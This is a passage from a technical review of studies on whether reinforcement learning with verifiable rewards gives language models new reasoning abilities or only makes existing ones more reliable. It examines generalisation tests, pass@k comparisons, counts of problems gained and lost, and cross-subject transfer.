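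The paper argues that training on hard problems helps with easy ones, but not the reverse. Its example is the 7B model, which scored 94.5% on Level 1 after training on Level 5, but 52.0% on Level 5 after training on Level 1. However, the model had scored 95.5% on Level 1 and 52.0% on Level 5 before training, so neither kind of training improved its score on the other level. The 3B results support the claim better. On new Level 5 problems, training on Level 1 raised the model's score from 22.5% to 32.5%, and training on Level 5 raised it to 47.5%. But the starting score may have been low by chance, because the same starting model had solved 43.5% of the Level 5 training problems.

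In another test, the team measured how far problems were in meaning from the training data. They converted 44,785 problems into vectors with a sentence encoder, trained the model on 2,000 that lay close together, and sorted the rest into five groups by distance. The table shows the change in accuracy from the starting model, in percentage points.

| Model | Closest | 2 | 3 | 4 | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
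| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The steady decline in both models is reasonable evidence that the gain shrinks with distance. The evidence that training did harm in the farthest group is weaker. Each group had 80 test problems, so the losses there amount to two or three problems. If training changed the outcome of one problem in ten, the margin of error would be about 7 points.

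For the last test, Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced a familiar rule in each problem with a false one. In one problem, the model must add and subtract before multiplying and dividing. Under that rule, (3x − 2) ÷ (x − 2) at x = 0 becomes 3 × (−2) ÷ (−2), which equals 3, but the trained model used the normal order and answered 1. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3B model and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7B model. Three PhD students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 5% unsolvable and 7% ambiguous, far too few to explain the drops.

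The drops show that the trained models often apply a familiar rule where the prompt forbids it. The paper gives no scores for the starting models on the altered problems, so it's unclear whether RL caused this.

### Choosing what to change

The distance between two problems' embeddings is a poor guide to how the problems differ. A problem in which a second pipe fills a tank and one in which it drains the tank would have nearly the same embedding, yet they need different methods. A test is more informative if researchers first choose a difference and then write problems that have it.

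This is easiest with a program that generates problems and computes their answers. Suppose a model trains on problems with two or three pipes, all of which fill the tank and take a whole number of hours. It also trains on separate problems about percentages. A tester could then generate the following sets.

| Test set | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same distribution | Two pipes take 4 and 12 hours | 3 hours |
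| More steps | Five pipes take 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Harder numbers | Two pipes take 1.5 and 3 hours | 1 hour |
| Held-out rule | One pipe fills in 3 hours, another empties in 6 | 6 hours |
| Combined skills | Pipes take 3 and 6 hours; when is the tank 40% full? | 0.8 hours |
| Two changes at once | The same five pipes, but the 4-hour one empties the tank | 6 hours |

If the trained model scores well on every set except the last, it can handle longer problems and the new rule separately but not together. Without the separate sets, the tester could not tell which change caused the failure.

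Researchers should run the starting model on the same tests. Suppose it scores 40% on problems with two pipes and 10% on problems with five, and the trained model scores 90% and 60%. Both models score 30 points lower on the longer problems, but training added 50 points on each set, so the gain generalised fully. Without the starting model's scores, the trained model's drop would look like a failure to generalise.

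The tester should also check how many answers to the longer problems reach the token limit. Before testing combined skills, the tester should confirm that the model can do each one separately. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the model never learned one of them, such as percentages.

### Changed rules and composed functions

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that gains from RL can carry over to a changed rule. In one of its tasks, a card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Given a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2, the model can answer 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 under the training rule. Under the test rule that sum is 27, and a correct solution is (13 − 9) × 3 × 2.

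A second task is to find a route through a city, with directions such as "north" in training and "left" in the test. In both tasks, RL improved performance under the changed rules, while SFT made it worse. The prompt states the rules, which are simple, so the test mainly shows whether a model still follows the prompt after training under a different rule. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also cites this line of work as evidence that SFT is useful preparation for RL, so the original paper's title, which contrasts the two methods, isn't a reason to skip SFT.

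*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* tests whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it already has. The model first learns a set of functions that transform strings. If g doubles every letter and f reverses the string, g turns "ab" into "aabb", and f turns that into "bbaa". RL on problems that combine two functions helped the model solve combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. Training the model to imitate solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

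The model learns the individual functions beforehand, so not knowing f or g can't explain a failure on f(g(x)). The result is therefore good evidence that RL taught the model to combine functions, though researchers dispute whether a model could find such solutions before RL if given enough attempts.

*OMEGA* (2025), which uses generated mathematics problems, reports less success with combined skills. It distinguishes between exploratory generalisation (to harder problems of a trained type), compositional (to problems that combine separately trained skills) and transformative (to problems where the familiar method works poorly and the solver needs an unusual one). RL clearly improved exploratory generalisation but had a limited effect on compositional generalisation and almost none on transformative generalisation.

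These findings are compatible because the two studies trained their models differently. The string study rewarded the model for combining two functions and then tested it on other combinations. *OMEGA* trained the skills separately, so the model was not trained to combine them. Researchers who claim that RL generalises "compositionally" should therefore say whether the training included combined problems.

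### Causal questions and the starting model's ability

Lu and colleagues tested transfer between types of question about cause and effect. Each problem specifies ten variables that can be 0 or 1, which variables influence which others, and all the probabilities. An association question asks how likely one variable is to be 1 after someone observes another. An intervention question asks the same after someone *sets* the other variable. A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if a variable had been different, given what someone actually observed.

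In one intervention question, v1 depends on v2 and v5, and v5 is 0 with probability 0.49. With v2 set to 0, v1 is 0 with probability 0.83 if v5 is 0, and 0.22 if v5 is 1. The chance that v1 is 0 is therefore 0.83 × 0.49 + 0.22 × 0.51, or about 0.52. Harder questions require summing over more variables.

The team tested two separate kinds of shift. They trained on one type of question and tested on the others, and within each type they compared questions whose answers depended on few or many variables. Training and test questions used different causal models. The main analysis left out questions where the observation or intervention hardly changed the answer, because a model could ignore it and still answer correctly.

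They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using either RLVR or SFT, and counted answers within 0.01 as correct.

| Comparison | Where RLVR did better | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Same question type as in training | Association and intervention, 7B and 32B | All types at 3B; counterfactual at every size |
| Different question type | 7B and 32B | 3B |
| Few or many relevant variables (7B and 32B) | Mostly the more complex questions | Mostly the simpler questions |

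The main SFT models learned to give the answer directly, while the RLVR models wrote out their reasoning, so comparing them does not separate the effect of RL from that of step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning alone had a large effect. On association and intervention questions, the 32B model was more accurate when it reasoned without fine-tuning than after SFT on direct answers.

The effect of RL depended on what the model could already do. The 7B and 32B models increasingly summed over a few variables at a time instead of writing out one enormous sum, and they made fewer errors in setting up the calculation. The 3B model rarely succeeded when it tried to calculate step by step, and after RL it mostly stated an answer without trying. In the counterfactual solutions the researchers read, no model attempted the construction these questions need, before or after training. Explaining the method in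 the prompt made little difference.

This fits how RLVR works, because it can only increase the frequency of solutions that a model already finds at least occasionally. The analysis of the models' reasoning is less certain than the accuracy results because it relies on classifications by OpenAI's o4-mini, which agreed with a human reader on 37 of 40 strategies but only 25 of 30 judgements about errors.

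### When a model drops the method it learned

A model can also learn a sound method and then fail to use it on unfamiliar problems. Pang and Wang (2026) found this in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* by reversing the string-function task. The model sees a function's code and an output, and must find several different inputs that produce that output.

In one problem, the function takes the absolute difference between each digit and the next, wrapping around from the last digit to the first. The output is 22. A model that reasons from the code writes |a − b| = 2 for the input digits a and b, and gets inputs such as 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative, enumeration, is to guess whole strings and check each one.

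They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits, and asked for two inputs each time. Six other functions served for testing under the same conditions. Harder tests asked for 3 to 6 inputs, used outputs of 6 to 10 digits, or did both. The largest shift used a new family of functions whose outputs are longer or shorter than their inputs. Each test had 1,024 problems, and the score was

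score = min(number of correct, different inputs, k) ÷ max(k, number of inputs given)

where k is the number of inputs requested. A model that gives four inputs when asked for three, and gets two right, scores 2/4, or 50%. This prevents it from raising its score by listing many guesses.

The trained model scored about 91% on the six unseen functions under the training conditions, so on an ordinary held-out test it would have appeared to have learned the task. It still scored above 80% when asked for more inputs, but it scored 6% on the new family of functions. The share of solutions that used derivation fell from 85% under the training conditions to 48%.

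Pang and Wang then trained another model on an equal mix of the original tasks and tasks where each output has exactly one possible input. The table compares the two models.

| Training | Score, training conditions | Score, largest shift | Derivation, largest shift | Mean score over three runs, largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | About 91% | 6.0% | 48.0% | 5.3% |
| With one-answer tasks | About 91% | 25.2% | 91.6% | 21.7% |

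The one-answer tasks restored derivation almost completely but left the score far below 91%. Giving up derivation was only part of the problem. Even if all of the first model's 6% came from the 48% of solutions that used derivation, those solutions scored only 12.5% on average. At that rate, using derivation 91.6% of the time would give a score of about 11%, well short of the second model's 25.2%. The second model must also have been better at derivation, unless the problems on which the first model guessed were easier to derive.

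Adding more functions with several correct inputs didn't help, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Pang and Wang argue that guessing almost never works when a task has only one answer. If only one of the 100,000 possible five-digit inputs is correct, finding it takes log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits of information. If 100 inputs are correct, it takes about 10 bits, and random guesses succeed 100 times as often. RLVR therefore favours deriving the answer more strongly when there is only one.

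This explanation is supported by a proof that, on average, RL credits each token with the change it makes to the chance of success. A step that raises this chance from 20% to 50% gets a credit of 0.3, while ruling out one guess among thousands gets almost none. The proof for GRPO assumes large groups of answers and ignores clipping. Two further experiments are consistent with the explanation. Lowering the token limit during training and adding restrictions on the digits each made derivation more common.

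However, models that used derivation more often did not always score higher. The model trained on three one-answer tasks for every original task used derivation most often, but scored lower than the model trained on equal numbers of each. It made more calculation errors and sometimes gave fewer inputs than requested, presumably because it had less practice at finding several.

The 6% score is hard to attribute to a single change. In the paper's sample problem from the largest shift, the output is 424331344 and the model has to find three inputs. The function adds the first and last digits, drops the last digit, and reduces everything to its remainder after division by 5. Compared with the training problems, the output is longer, the model has to find more inputs, and the function comes from a new family. To isolate the effect of the new family, a tester would keep the outputs at 4 to 6 digits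 and ask for two inputs.

At least in this example, the shift doesn't make the problem hard for someone who reads the code. Adding a 0 to the end of the output gives a valid input, 4243313440, and replacing its first digit with 9 gives another. The low score therefore isn't due only to every problem being intrinsically difficult.

A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, classified the solutions used to calculate the derivation figures. Its labels matched the researchers' on 96 of 100 solutions, so random mistakes can't explain the difference between 48% and 91.6%. But it was told to put solutions that get stuck repeating themselves in a separate category, even if they began with derivation, and the published figures count that category as enumeration. Some of the apparent switch to enumeration may therefore be derivation that got stuck.

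The researchers also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal activity. For the first model, it predicted the method better than chance at the start of the chain of thought, before the model had analysed the function. This suggests the model often settled on a method in advance, though the classifier might also have picked up early signs that the model was about to get stuck.

The main results come from a single starting model, which Pang and Wang chose because the task was at the edge of its ability. They left two others out of the main study: Llama 3.1 8B, which reached only 27.1% under the training conditions, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which reached 97.8% after just 20 steps of training. The main results show that a model can stop using a method it has learned, but not how common this is or whether stronger models do it.

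### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Experiments can only sample the problems a model might meet. A generalisation bound instead gives a minimum accuracy on new problems that holds with a stated probability. Such bounds are often vacuous, meaning so loose that they rule nothing out. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived useful ones for a model with 4 billion parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ,

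accuracy on new prompts ≥ accuracy on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) ÷ 2m]

Here m is the number of training prompts, n is the number of answers sampled per prompt, and C is the number of bits needed to store the change training made to the model. Intuitively, a very small change cannot store the answers to a very large number of questions.

Suppose the change fits into 5,000 bits, and there are 450,000 training prompts with 64 answers each. With δ = 0.05, the amount subtracted is about 7 percentage points. If the model solves 70% of the training prompts, then with 95% confidence it should solve at least 63% of new ones.

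Ordinary RLVR changes far too many of a model's parameters for this to work. The team therefore trained one model with ordinary RLVR, then trained a student, a much more restricted copy of the starting model, to imitate it. The student kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above that of the starting model, Qwen3.5-4B. About 2 points of the gap between guaranteed and measured accuracy come from estimating accuracy on 4,096 training prompts instead of all of them.

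The guarantee covers the student, not the more accurate model it imitates. It assumes that the training prompts are independent samples from the same distribution as the new ones, and that they were not used to produce the starting model. The mathematics prompts come from a public collection dating from 2024, so Qwen3.5-4B may have seen them in pretraining. If so, its accuracy on them could be higher than on new problems, and the guarantee would not strictly apply.

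The theorem gives no guarantee based on training accuracy for problems from a different distribution, such as longer ones or ones with a new rule. The paper's extension to that case requires a set of such problems with known answers. The bound then amounts to the score on those problems minus a margin for sampling error, and no longer depends on how small the change to the model was.

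## Comparing the trained model with the one it started from

A model that solves more problems after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve problems that were beyond it, or it may now solve on the first attempt problems that it used to solve once in twenty. Its single-attempt score rises in both cases. To tell them apart, testers sample the starting and trained models many times on the same problems and compare pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts, as k grows. With enough attempts, the starting model should catch up if training only made existing successes more reliable, but stay behind if training added an ability.

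### Estimating pass@k

The tester samples n answers to each problem, where n is at least k, and counts the correct ones, c. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n are all wrong. A model's score on a test is the average over its problems. If two of ten answers are correct, C(8, 4) is 70 and C(10, 4) is 210, so pass@4 is 1 − 70/210, or about 67%.

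A simpler method would calculate 1 − 0.8⁴ from the observed success rate of 0.2, which gives 59%. Averaged over many repetitions, this method underestimates the true pass@k, whereas the formula above is unbiased and gives the true value. A single estimate can still be imprecise. At the last point of a curve, for example, n equals k, so each problem contributes only a 1 if any answer was correct or a 0 if none was.

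A model may be able to solve a problem even if all its sampled answers are wrong. With 95% confidence, n failures in a row show only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,024 attempts.

### How two curves can cross

Suppose a starting model has a 5% chance of success per attempt on 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 50% of the problems and never solves the others. Its pass@k is 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^k) before training and 0.5 × (1 − 0.1^k) afterwards.

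| Attempts (k) | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 44.8% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 51.3% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 77.0% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 80.0% | 50.0% |

The trained model scores well above the one it started from when each gets one attempt, but below it when each gets 64. Their curves cross between 19 and 20 attempts.

These curves don't show which problems each model solves. The 50% that the trained model solves may all be among the 80% that the starting model solves, in which case training added no new problems and lost 30% of the full set. Or they may include all of the 20% that the starting model never solves, plus 30% that it sometimes does. The curves would be the same in both cases, so a tester also has to compare the models problem by problem to find out whether training added anything.

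### Evidence that the starting model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for a wide range of open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters with models that other groups had trained from them using RLVR. The six mathematics tests ranged from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also compared models trained to write code and to answer questions about images. Both models in each pair received the same prompt, without worked examples.

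The trained models led at small k, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, which contains many physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at k = 128. The curves for code and images followed the same pattern.

The team also listed the problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a published excerpt of about 50 programming problems, the trained coding model solved one problem that its starting model had missed, but failed on four that the starting model had solved.

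The team measured the perplexity of the trained model's solutions under the starting model to see whether the starting model could have written them. On two AIME problems, it was as low as the perplexity of answers that the starting model itself tended to write. This is weaker evidence than the curves, partly because it covers only two problems and partly because perplexity is an average over tokens, so a single unusual step barely changes it. A token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 might be the idea that solves the problem, but it raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1%.

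Yue and colleagues conclude that current RLVR methods help a model find correct answers in fewer attempts but do not produce fundamentally new reasoning, and that the starting model's abilities limit what the trained model can do. They suggest that better exploration, or training with several rounds of feedback, might overcome this limit. In their experiments, distillation, which is SFT on solutions written by a stronger model, raised the whole curve.

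In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, and tested at several points. The figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@1 | New Omni-MATH problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
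| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on new problems from the same collection, so most of the later gain was specific to the training problems. Over the whole run, pass@256 on the new problems fell by 5.2 points, or about 43 of the 821 problems.

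On MATH-500, however, six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO at step 150, left pass@256 slightly above the starting model's 96.2%. One percentage point on that test is only five problems, so neither these rises nor the later fall to 95.4% means much. Still, the rises are at odds with the paper's claim that starting models consistently outperform trained ones at large k.

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's output less varied, which might explain why extra attempts help it less. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was about as varied as the starting model's. This improved its pass@k slightly, but the starting model's was still higher.

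### Counting the problems gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sorted problems by whether only the starting model, only the trained model, both or neither solved them in any attempt. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem, except OLMo 2, which had 256. The problems covered mathematics, science, code, factual questions and puzzles, but OLMo 2 was tested only on mathematics.

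| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more problems than it gained. McNemar's test gives p-values of about 0.01 or less for the first four models, but 0.34 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus and 0.14 for OLMo 2, where the difference could be due to chance. The losses are small compared with the number of problems that both the trained model and the one it started from solved.

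The leash in the title refers to how the training works. GRPO can reinforce a solution only if the model produces it, and *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that a solution with probability p takes an average of 1/p attempts to appear. If p is 1 in 10,000 and training samples 16 answers per visit to a question, the solution will appear about once in 625 visits. Meanwhile, training strengthens more common solutions, which lowers this one's probability further.

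Lee and colleagues tried to shorten the search by adding a brief hint, such as the name of a theorem, to some attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way with 8 attempts per question averaged 48.9% on five mathematics tests. Ordinary GRPO reached 45.4% with 8 attempts and needed 32 to reach 48.7%. This fits the idea that the main difficulty is finding good solutions, but these are pass@1 scores and don't show whether the model solved problems it could never solve before.

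Further training does not always cause these losses. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same dataset with SFT and, separately, with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. SFT maintained or raised pass@256 on all six mathematics tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, DAPO scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but SFT scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

### Lucky answers at large k

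When k is large, a model can solve many problems by guessing. A program that picked one of the 1,000 possible AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of solving any given problem within 1,024 attempts (1 − 0.999^1024). Models don't guess uniformly, but a model whose wrong answers vary more has more chances to hit the right one. Wu and colleagues found that RLVR made the final answers less varied in every comparison they ran, so the starting model should benefit more from lucky guesses.

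Wen and colleagues therefore proposed CoT-pass@k, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The formula is the same, except that c is the number of answers that meet both conditions. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained from it, on five mathematics tests. The starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-pass@k for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to k = 1,024.

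AIME 2025 is the more persuasive of the two, because the contest was held after the starting model was trained. The trained model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, since the starting model soon solved most problems with sound reasoning or from memory. There was no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

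There were too many solutions to check by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times. Its mistakes matter more as k grows. If a starting model reaches the right answer by luck 50 times, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of unsound chains, the judge has a 64% chance of accepting at least one. That error would make the trained model's lead look smaller. But the judge might also reject sound solutions from the starting model because they skip steps, which would make the lead look larger. The team checked some of the judgements by hand and got similar results with strict and lenient voting rules.

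Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the starting model produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 for the starting model and 4 of 6 for the trained model, excluding one unclear case.

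However, one of the two solutions they print as examples of correct reasoning by the starting model contains a mistake. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The residents own 2,024 items in total, 437 people own exactly two and 234 own exactly three. Everyone owns at least one, so the number x who own all four satisfies

2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900

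and x is 73. The model set up this equation but wrote 1,924 for the total, then 805 for 437 + 2 × 234, which is really 905. The two errors cancel, and it answered 73. A lenient reader might accept the solution because the equation is right, but a strict one would count it as luck, or as a sign that the model remembered the answer.

Guessing is a poor explanation for the crossing on programming tests, because a program must pass every test case. Wen and colleagues studied only mathematics, so their reply does not rebut the programming results.

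### Longer training

Liu, Diao and colleagues replied differently in *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025). They argue that earlier experiments often covered a single subject and stopped before the model had time to explore. They trained on several subjects for much longer and took steps to keep the model exploring, such as periodically replacing GRPO's reference copy of the model. They report new patterns of reasoning and gains on puzzles where the starting model did poorly, but also some loss in pass@k.

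*The Invisible Leash*, which shares four authors with ProRL, used ProRL's models as its main example. Its results partly support each side. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a graph with 20 vertices, the first ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts. On another graph-colouring task, it solved 96% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting legs, it solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

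The second ProRL model solved 9 of the 136 mathematics problems that the starting model had failed (6.6%) and 39 of the 705 it had failed outside mathematics (5.5%), so the two rates are about the same. Wu and colleagues stress that these newly solved problems made up only 0.7% of the trained model's successes in mathematics, compared with 3.6% outside it. But the starting model had failed far fewer problems in mathematics, which left less room for improvement there.

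Longer training alone doesn't produce such gains. In the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, pass@256 fell as training went on. Wu and colleagues saw the same with a small model distilled by DeepSeek, whose pass@256 on OlympiadBench dropped from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps of DAPO. ProRL's results must therefore come partly from its mix of tasks or its other changes to the algorithm, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

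### Learning a task from almost no successes

The strongest evidence for a new ability comes from a task that the starting model practically never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of programming problems. One part is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a text language for these factories, in which one kind of instruction removes a colour from the front of the tape and another adds one to the end. A typical puzzle is to build a factory that accepts only tapes containing green, green, red, blue, blue.

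Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles of this type in 128 attempts each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%. GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce.

The team then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This reward stopped helping after about 100 steps. Fewer than 1% of answers were fully correct by then, but the model had begun to produce some. The team then switched to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps before rising sharply, and the model ended at 100% on the test puzzles.

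Lucky guesses can't explain a jump from under 0.02% to near-perfect accuracy, and the model is unlikely to have memorised solutions because the language was new. For practical purposes, it learned to do something it could not do before. But the result depended on partial credit, which isn't available for many mathematics problems. On a harder type of puzzle, the model's partial-credit score rose slightly and then levelled off, and it never produced a full solution.

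Easier puzzles could replace partial credit if they were of the right kind. Practice at recognising colour patterns led to success on the target puzzles, but practice at reading the tape as a number did not, although the two were about equally hard. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), whose full title includes "Beyond the Base Model", also concerns training in stages.

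DELTA also tests how far a new skill generalises, by training the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, using only basic versions of six kinds of problem. The trained model solved 70% to 85% of new basic problems, 50% to 75% of easy ones, 15% to 50% of medium ones and less than 10% of hard ones. It also solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two kinds, such as a moving box with gravity, which is much better than the results for combined skills in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that parts of a program are easier to combine than steps of a mathematical argument. The model still scored close to zero on problems with special starting conditions that produce perfectly periodic motion.

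### When training adds successes

These studies used different models, tasks and rewards, and nobody outside the developers knows exactly what Qwen saw in pretraining. To control these factors, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained their own models from scratch. Each had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve. The team then applied GRPO with problems of different lengths and tested the models on problems that took up to 20 operations. An attempt counted only if every step and the answer were correct, which addresses Wen and colleagues' objection.

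| Test problems | Starting model | Effect of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 operations | Solves nearly all within 128 attempts | Raises pass@1 but not pass@128, whatever the training problems |
| 11 to 14 operations | Solves some within 128 attempts | Raises pass@128 when training uses problems of 11 to 14 operations |
| 15 to 20 operations | Solves almost none | Also raises pass@128 when training uses problems of 11 to 14 operations |

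On the harder problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the training problems were well chosen. Problems that were too easy taught the model little new, and those that were too hard produced too few successes to learn from. The authors recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but sometimes solves when given many attempts.

This largely reconciles the two sides. Yue and colleagues mostly used familiar kinds of mathematics and code, where the starting models could already solve many of the problems given enough attempts. Sun and colleagues used puzzles in an invented language, and partial credit made it possible for the model to learn to solve them. The string-function study in the last section is also consistent with this explanation, since its model had already learned the individual functions before it learned to combine them.

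The top row of the table partly reflects a ceiling effect, however. A model that already solves nearly every problem within 128 attempts has little room to improve at k = 128. This can explain why RLVR fails to raise pass@k, but not why RLVR often lowered it in the studies by Yue's and Wu's teams.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the word problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. When simple problems in the new setting made up 0.1% or less of pretraining, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. At 1%, the skills transferred even to problems of 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues call 1% sparse exposure, but it amounts to 100 million of the 10 billion pretraining tokens, which is a lot of practice in one setting.

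They also tested mid-training, an extra stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning that uses next-token prediction on problems similar to those in the reinforcement learning. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. A tester who compares the final model with the one from before mid-training would credit reinforcement learning with the effects of both stages.

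These results come from tiny models trained on only one kind of problem. The other studies test models with up to 32 billion parameters, and most are from 2025. Outsiders can rarely repeat the comparison on the strongest commercial models, because developers seldom release the starting model.

### What pass@k can and cannot settle

With a fixed number of attempts, pass@k can show which model solves more problems, and a problem-by-problem count can show which problems the model started or stopped solving after training. Neither can prove that the starting model lacked an ability, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text. In a strict sense, nearly every solution is already present in the starting model. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 100,000 to 90%. The starting model has only about a 1% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts, so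 a tester who stopped there would probably call the success new. But the starting model would almost certainly solve it in a million attempts, and the tester would then count the ability as already present.

Pass@k also doesn't measure how the model solved a problem. A trained model might replace a long enumeration with a short proof and still get the same score, and you would have to read the solutions to see the change. Pass@1 alone can't show whether the model learned something new or just uses methods it already had more often, since even training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score.

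For a user, how many attempts they can make often matters more than whether an ability is new. In the constructed example, the starting model needs 20 attempts on average to solve a problem it is able to solve, and someone has to recognise the right answer among them. The trained model needs about 1.1, which makes it far more useful when nothing can check the answers. A programmer with a good set of tests and enough computing power for many attempts might do better with the starting model, which would eventually solve 80% of the problems instead of 50%.

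## Testing on other subjects and on new problems

Reinforcement learning on mathematics might make a model better at law, worse at it, or neither, and more mathematics tests will not show which. Researchers can train small open models on one subject and test them on others. Outsiders cannot do this with the strongest commercial models, so they test those on new games and unsolved problems.

### Training on one subject and testing on the rest

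A study of transfer compares the trained model with its starting model in each subject. Careful studies also train a second copy of the starting model on the same problems with SFT, as a control. Suppose the starting model scores 40% in mathematics and 60% in law. After RL on mathematics, it scores 70% in mathematics and 62% in law, while the SFT copy scores 68% and 45%. RL beats SFT by 17 points in law, but only 2 of those points come from RL improving the model, and the other 15 come from SFT making it worse.

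Three studies from June and July 2025 used versions of this design and reached different conclusions. Huan, Li and colleagues, in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that RL on mathematics helped well beyond mathematics. Hu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Breaking Barriers*, found that gains often vanish in other subjects. Cheng, Hao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, found that whether gains carried over depended on the subject tested. Only Huan, Li and colleagues included an SFT control.

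| Study | Starting model | Training problems | Result in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base | 47,000 in mathematics | Higher scores on all eight tests |
| Hu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 in mathematics, code or knowledge | After mathematics, an average loss of 1.8 points |
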